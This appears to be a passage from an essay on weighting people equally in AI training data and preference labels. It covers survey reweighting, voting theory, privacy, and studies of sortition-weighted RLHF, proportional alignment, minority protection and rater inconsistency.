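A writer in B had 50 times the weight of a writer in A before the correction and has 450 times as much after it. Under weighted majority voting, when the two writers in B agree, they now need only one writer in A to agree with them to win. When they disagree, they cancel out and the majority in A decides. Only text from more members of B would help, because even if each author counted for one text, each of the two would still stand for a quarter of the population.

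Pollsters have run into a similar problem. In 2016, a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times included a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Donald Trump. Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, quotes a New York Times article reporting that the man sometimes had 30 times the average respondent's weight. He alone was enough to raise Trump's support among black voters to double digits. His effect on the overall result was often less than a percentage point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016). The poll also included a heavily weighted young black Clinton supporter, who moved the figures the other way.

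A pollster can cap the weights, but then the group again counts for less than its target share. With a cap of 2, group B would have only 29% of the total. Gelman prefers a statistical model that estimates the views of small groups partly from similar people in other groups, so that one respondent has less influence. Such a model would infer some of B's views from the views of A's writers. That may be a better estimate than one based on two people's opinions, but it relies less on B's own judgments. Gelman also concedes that no such model can correct a sample whose members hold views unusual for people with their traits.

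### Conditions for treating people alike

Reweighting can make people, and not just groups, count equally if four conditions hold:

- The developer knows which texts come from the same person.
- Every kind of person has written something.
- Within each group, whether people write is unrelated to what they think.
- There is one agreed list of groups, and the size of each is known.

Even then, people are equal only in expectation. Suppose A and B have 500,000 members each, and 900 random members of A and 100 random members of B write one text each. A member of A has a 900 in 500,000 chance of getting a weight of 0.56, and a member of B has a 100 in 500,000 chance of getting a weight of 5, so each has an expected weight of about 0.001. If Anna and Bala swapped judgments before anyone knew who would write, the expected share of each view would stay the same. Once the writers are known, swapping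 a writer's judgment with that of someone who didn't write can change the result, as it can after the draw in an equal-chance lottery.

The third condition is the hardest to defend. Wu notes that the sample can't be used to test it, since it contains nothing about the opinions of people who aren't in it. Suppose half of B's members think gambling is wrong, but they are four times as likely to write about it as the other half. Then 80% of B's texts call it wrong. If A's texts are typical of A, the true share of the whole population who think gambling is wrong is 40%. The unweighted texts gave 35% and the weighted ones give 55%, so reweighting has tripled the error, from 5 percentage points to 15, and made a minority view look like the majority view.

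Weighting can also increase error in practice. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, cites a comparison of 17 online samples in which weighting increased the error in 12. A larger sample does not remove the bias. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, a response to Wu, describes a large sample whose estimate is off by ten percentage points although its reported standard error is close to zero.

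But a very skewed sample can give good results. Mercer describes a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 American presidential election. Respondents were 93% male and only 1% were 65 or older, yet after adjustment the poll came closer to the national vote than an average of other polls. The pollsters knew which party people identified with, which predicts votes very well. They also had 345,000 respondents, so even 1% was about 3,400 people. A developer doing the same for moral judgments would need to know something equally informative about each writer, such as their religion. Mercer thinks demographic traits alone are probably not enough.

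### Equal weight and privacy

To count people equally, a developer has to link everything a person has written, including what they wrote under other names. To sort writers into groups, it also needs to know traits such as their country, age or religion. Many people use pseudonyms so that others can't link their writing or learn these traits.

Pseudonyms now give much less protection than they used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people at low cost. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and their system still correctly identified about two thirds of them. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than most.

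Such methods could help a developer weight writers equally, but the developer would then hold a record of what named people think about gambling, sex and religion. Some people would probably stop writing about these subjects if they knew. Whether people stay silent would then depend even more on their opinions, which would make the third condition even harder to meet.

The theory of voting suggests that a developer can't avoid this conflict by finding a cleverer rule. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* studies elections in which one person can vote under several unverified names, which is what "anonymity" refers to in the title. It looks for rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or staying away. With two options, such a rule can follow the voters only when they are unanimous, and otherwise it has to toss a coin. If 999 names call gambling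 wrong and one calls it fine, each option has a 50% chance of winning, since one person might be behind all 999.

These rules do treat people alike. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that rules of this general kind are anonymous in the sense of the exchange test. They achieve this by almost ignoring how many people hold each view. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that the bleak results assume extra votes cost nothing, which is nearly true of posting another text online.

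Raters are easier to reweight than web writers because they can agree to the arrangement beforehand. An account number is also enough to link one person's labels without revealing their name to the people who train the model.

### Choosing the groups and the population

The choice of groups used for reweighting can change the result. When the Los Angeles Times stopped adjusting its 2016 poll for how people said they had voted in 2012, the lead switched from Trump to Clinton in three of the 14 weeks. The newspaper had reason to include past votes, because people who don't always vote are often missing from polls. But some people falsely remember voting for the winner, so the adjustment can introduce error.

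A finer list of groups captures more of the differences between people but leaves fewer people in each group. Hadfield and Konya divide the world by country, gender and age, which gives 2,699 groups. They applied these groups to an international survey about AI with an average of 1,075 respondents per round. After weighting, each round was only about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. A shorter list would give steadier results but would treat people as interchangeable when they may not be. Somebody has to decide whether to also divide people by religion or caste, for example.

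Somebody also has to choose the population that the weights should match. Suppose that people in three places each agree among themselves about gambling:

| Place | People | Countries | Languages | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large country with a single language | 60 million | 1 | 1 | Leave it alone |
| Three small countries that share a language | 15 million | 3 | 1 | License it |
| One country with three languages | 25 million | 1 | 3 | Ban it |

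With equal weight per person, "leave it alone" wins with 60%. With equal weight per country, "license it" wins with three countries out of five, and with equal weight per language, "ban it" wins with three languages out of five. Only the first method is anonymous over people. If the small countries have 5 million people each, equal weight per country makes each person there count twelve times as much as a person in the large one.

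Hadfield and Konya weight by person but call this a normative choice. They say a survey on adapting to climate change might reasonably give more weight to the countries most at risk. A developer who treats raters as a small legislature, in Coyne's sense, also has to say which community the raters represent. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights concentrates power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

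### What weights on labels can reach

Raters' labels raise a further problem, even if the developer knows who supplied each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which preferences a model could learn from pooled labels if the developer were free to choose the weight of each person's labels.

They assume, as in their analysis of pooled training, that a person's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of its features. Let d be how much more a person likes the first of two responses than the second. The person then chooses the first with probability

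σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

which is 50% when d = 0 and about 99% when d = 5.

Suppose Anna, Bala and Carmen are the raters. On the first query, Bala strongly prefers a response in favour of banning gambling, and the other two moderately prefer the other response. On the second query, Anna is the one with the strong preference. The two responses to the third query differ in both of the ways that the earlier pairs did, so each person's d on that query is the sum of their d's on the first two.

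| Query | Anna's d | Bala's d | Carmen's d | Average d | First response chosen, by average d | First response chosen, by equal label weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 5 | −2 | 0.33 | 58% | 41% |
| Second | 5 | −2 | −2 | 0.33 | 58% | 41% |
| Third | 3 | 3 | −4 | 0.67 | 66% | 64% |

In the paper's Proposition 7, the developer can set a separate weight for each person on each query. Training can then reach any preferences whose d, on every query, lies between the raters' lowest and highest values. This range includes every weighted average of the raters' preferences. To reach the equal average here, the developer would give Bala 53% of the weight on the first query and Anna 53% on the second.

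Proposition 8 covers uniform weights, with one third for each rater on every query. The raters' preferences then fix the choice rate for each query, as in the last column. Ignoring differences that would not affect choices on these queries, at most one set of preferences can match all these rates, whatever mix of queries the developer uses. There may be none, as in this example. A choice rate of 41% corresponds to d = −0.36, so a model that matched the first two queries would have d = −0.72 on the third and choose the first response 33% of the time, not the 64% needed to match the labels. Training would still produce a compromise model, which would depend on how often each query occurred.

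Conversely, Proposition 9 shows that if every query occurs in training and the model matches the weighted choice rates perfectly, its preferences must lie in the range that Proposition 7 describes. Reweighting therefore can't introduce a preference from outside the pool. If Bala were not a rater, d on the first query would be −2 whatever weights the developer gave Anna and Carmen.

These results assume that the features are fixed and that there are enough labels to measure everyone's choice rates accurately. The developer also can't work out the right weights for Proposition 7 without already knowing how strongly each person prefers each response, and a developer who knew that could calculate the average directly.

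### Equal labels and average preferences

Equal label weights fail to give the average because a label records little about how strongly a person feels. With d = 5, Bala chooses the first response 99% of the time. Doubling the strength of his preference would raise that rate by less than one percentage point, though the change would count in full in the average.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that developers can't learn how people rank responses on average from pooled labels alone. For example, three people who each have d = −0.36 on the first query would choose the first response 41% of the time, the same rate as Anna, Bala and Carmen combined. The two groups' pooled labels would look the same, even though the average d is negative for the first group and positive for Anna, Bala and Carmen.

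Knowing that two labels came from the same person already helps. If each rater answered the first query twice, Anna, Bala and Carmen would choose the first response both times in 34% of cases, while the three people with identical preferences would do so in only 17%. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs like these to estimate how much people disagree and to correct the training for it, though only approximately. For an exact result, they suggest learning each type of person's preferences separately and then averaging them, which takes more resources.

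But the average is no more anonymous than equal label weights, because neither method's result would change if Anna and Bala exchanged preferences. They differ in whether a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Judgment aggregation offers no basis for choosing between them on that point, because it deals only in yes-or-no judgments. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but say that the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

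## Trials of reweighting

Reweighting has had modest effects. When researchers weighted raters to match the American population, the resulting model beat an unweighted one in 52% of comparisons. Other methods shift influence more sharply, but they lower average satisfaction or leave other groups worse off. In pretraining, developers already give small languages extra weight, though mainly to make models better at those languages.

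### Repeating small languages

A common way to give small languages more weight is to raise each language's share of the text to a power between 0 and 1, then rescale the results so they add up to one. A power of 1 changes nothing, and a power of 0 gives all languages equal shares. Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. With a power of 0.5, the shares become 91% and 9%, and the model trains on each text in the small language about ten times as often as on each text in the large one.

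AfriqueLLM needed at most three passes over its Hausa text to reach equal shares, but some languages would need far more. Raising Kinyarwanda's share of Common Crawl to its speakers' share of the world's population would take more than fifty passes through the Kinyarwanda pages for each pass through the rest. A model learns less from each further pass over the same text and eventually starts to memorise it.

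Repeating text also adds no new writers. In many small languages, most of the text comes from Bible websites and Wikipedia, so repeating it would mainly give more weight to translated scripture.

Because developers give text in small languages extra weight to improve a model's command of those languages, the natural tests are tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. A model can improve at those tasks without its answers about gambling moving any closer to the speakers' views. The studies described earlier that did measure opinions involved new text, such as scripted Chinese news or extra Arabic text, so they don't isolate the effect of repeating existing text on moral judgments.

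### A panel drawn by lottery

Raters' labels are easier to experiment with, because researchers can know who supplied each one. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed sortition, the lottery method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members.

One trial used PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations that records raters' demographic traits and their scores for the chatbots' responses. To represent American adults, a computer drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters by lottery, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. No larger panel could meet the quotas. The lottery made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Raters with the same traits had the same chance.

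The researchers then trained models in two ways. Panel training used only the choices of the 145 panel members. Reweighted training used everybody's choices and weighted each rater by their chance of selection. Under both methods, a rater who made 200 comparisons counts for no more than an otherwise similar rater who made 20.

The two methods have the same goal on average. Let Lᵢ be the average penalty that a model incurs on rater i's choices, and πᵢ that rater's chance of selection. Panel training minimises the average of Lᵢ over the panel. Since rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, the expected value of this average is

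(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)/145,

which is what reweighted training minimises.

With a single trait, the method gives the same relative weights as post-stratification. Suppose each of the 900 texts from group A and 100 from group B in the earlier example came from a different rater, and a panel of 100 had to include 50 raters from each group. A member of A would have a 5.6% chance of selection and a member of B a 50% chance, so the member of B would get nine times the weight, as before.

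Sana and colleagues judged the results against a "constitution" of 75 clauses about how a chatbot should behave. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative of the country, had proposed and voted on the clauses in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings. The table shows the average number of rivals, out of four, that each version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat.

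| Training data | Raters | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative American sample | 230 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 1.49 |

The versions ranked in the same order for Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters. The gap between reweighted and unweighted training grew from 0.04 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest. In direct comparisons between the largest models, the reweighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel version beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

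### Why the panel did better

Better representation can't easily explain why the panel beat reweighting, since both methods are meant to represent the same population. Chance in the selection of panelists is one possible explanation, because Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel and their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between panels.

The models also differed in how often they repeated their training data. Every trained model received the same number of updates, so the panel model went over its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the models trained on all raters went over theirs only twice. The researchers repeated the panel training with fewer updates and the order stayed the same, but the panel model still made about 12 passes.

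Even the small gain from reweighting may not be due to the demographic weights. Reweighted training also stops raters who made many comparisons from counting for more, and that change could account for some or all of the gain. Anonymity over the raters requires equal weight per rater. The demographic weights depart from this to treat people outside the pool more equally.

The panel matched American quotas for each trait separately, so a British Protestant could help fill the quota for Protestants. Only 56 of its 145 members were based in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Even a panel made up entirely of Americans would represent only one country and exclude people like Bala.

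A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a second dataset and describes the correction as "dataset-dependent". Panel training gave the strongest result on PRISM. Reweighting was more competitive where restricting training to a panel would have thrown away much higher-quality data.

### Estimating shares of opinion without group labels

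Sortition requires a record of each rater's traits. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, avoid this requirement by grouping people according to the answer they like best and estimating the size of each group from pairwise choices alone.

Suppose a population ranks three policies on gambling as follows:

- 40% would leave it alone, with licensing as their second choice and a ban last.
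- 35% would ban it, with licensing second and leaving it alone last.
- 25% would license it, with leaving it alone second and a ban last.

The developer sees only how often people choose one policy over another. Everybody whose first choice is a ban picks it over any alternative, so the share of people who put a ban first can't exceed the ban's lowest share in any head-to-head comparison, which is 35%. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit for every answer and make each answer's probability proportional to its limit.

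| Answer | First choice of | Worst head-to-head result | Probability under the method | Probability if the head-to-head winner always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| License it | 25% | 60% | 44% | 100% |
| Ban it | 35% | 35% | 26% | 0% |

The limits add up to 135%, so each group's favourite gets at least 1/1.35, or 74%, of the group's share of the population. Licensing gets more than its share because pairwise choices don't distinguish a popular compromise from a popular first choice.

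Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: an answer never becomes less likely because people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers one answer to another, the method favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of people who put it first. The fraction can depend on the population's rankings, but it is always above zero.
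- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with a share w of the population cannot push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance also satisfies all four, with α = 1. But developers can't run that lottery from pairwise choices alone, because populations with different first choices can produce identical pairwise results. If there are M possible answers, no method based on these choices can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

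The third axiom also conflicts with majority rule. Licensing beats each of the other policies head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A rule that always chose the Condorcet winner would give nothing to the 75% of people with other first choices. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the method gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

One trial tested the trade-off between proportionality and favouring the head-to-head winner on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, every film got at least 49% of its share of first choices, and people preferred the method's picks to random ones 60% of the time. When the method favoured the head-to-head winner, people preferred its picks 78% of the time, but the 49% minimum fell to zero.

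A trial with a three-billion-parameter language model and simulated raters was less successful. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got less than 9% of its share under the most proportional setting and practically nothing under a standard training method. On preferences about writing style, it got 50% under the most proportional setting and 38% under the standard method. Kim and colleagues present these results only as initial evidence that the method can work on language models.

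Like other training on pooled labels, the method treats raters alike only if they supply equal numbers of labels. It also can't correct for people missing from the pool.

### Protecting the people a model serves worst

Another approach is to judge a model by the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) fits a separate scoring function to each group's choices, then trains the model to make the lowest group score as high as possible.

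The method works badly when the worst-served group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the method's original experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before the model served it roughly as well as the majority. With less, the scoring function for the minority was too inaccurate to protect it.

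SharedRep-RLHF, a successor to MaxMin-RLHF, assumes that all groups judge responses by the same traits but weight them differently. It learns the traits from everybody's choices and uses each group's own choices only to learn how much the group cares about each trait. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved on MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%. It has a drawback similar to that of Gelman's model for small survey groups, since some of what it infers about a minority comes from other people's choices.

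Whether this kind of protection is anonymous depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups are countries, a small country can have as much influence as a large one, so each of its people counts for more. If the groups are clusters of people with similar preferences, two people who swap preferences also swap clusters, and the result stays the same.

Developers can also protect individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses by people in five countries. They estimated the preferences of the 2,387 raters who had made at least 20 choices, then calculated each person's welfare under each rule, measured as the gain over a model that picks responses at random.

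Training on pooled labels, an equal-chance lottery and a rule that maximises total welfare all left some people below zero. The lottery's total welfare was also 26% below the maximum possible. The researchers made the same calculation for three other datasets.

| Dataset | Total welfare lost under the lottery | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
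| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine (whose lives to save) | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss from using the lottery is larger when people are more evenly divided, and it is largest for the trolley-style dilemmas of the Moral Machine. The figure for that dataset is rough because the estimated preferences correctly predicted only about 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

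A *harm floor* prevents the losses to individuals by maximising total welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a set level. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted total in which some people at the floor get extra weight. The weights are therefore unequal, but the rule can still be anonymous. If everyone starts with the same weight and floor, the extra weight depends only on people's preferences. Two people who exchanged preferences would also exchange weights, and the outcome would not change.

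Harm floors protected everyone as intended on Community Alignment, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A small number of people caused most of this drop. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed one of them from the calculation, everyone else was better off.

### Training on the answers of badly matched groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct a model for particular groups by giving it more of those groups' survey answers. They asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to rate how important God is in a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. The model answered as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. They compared its answers with those in the World Values Survey, using the same kind of distance as Santurkar and colleagues.

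The five worst matches were all groups of Americans. The model's answers also varied much less than people's. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10, but the model answered 5 about 90% of the time when representing them.

For each of the five groups, the researchers took the most common answer to each of 236 questions unrelated to religion. Further training on these 1,180 examples took less than 15 minutes. It reduced the model's distance from the five groups on the question about God by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five. The model can't simply have memorised the groups' answers to that question, because the training examples left out religion.

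The training also made the model match other groups less well. Afterward, its worst matches were with older Chinese people, and no longer with any of the original five groups. The training may have moved answers up the scale for everyone. That would bring the model closer to Americans, whose average answer is 6.7, and further from Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8.

The shift is measurable, but only on a single question about religion and only when the model is assigned the role of a given kind of person. It doesn't show that the model would judge gambling differently without an assigned role. Training on each group's most common answer also leaves out the group's minority views, even though the aim was to match the whole range of its answers.

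### Whether the labels record preferences

All these methods assume that a label records something the rater thinks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by looking for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

The researchers found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a short greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were the same each time, and judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference to report. In another 14, they judged that the rater had probably formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West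 is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

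These inconsistencies don't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

The changed verdicts are not necessarily better. A person who rates everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so the link between consistency and high harm ratings may come partly from people who call nearly everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a trained model.

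Filtering by consistency also counts people unequally, on the ground that some labels carry more information than others. It resembles weighting by reliability, except that a consistent rater may be consistently wrong. Demographic weights can't replace it, because age, ideology and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer who gives an underrepresented group nine times the weight also gives that weight to any answers its members made up on the spot. Asking raters a few questions twice would at least show how common such answers are.
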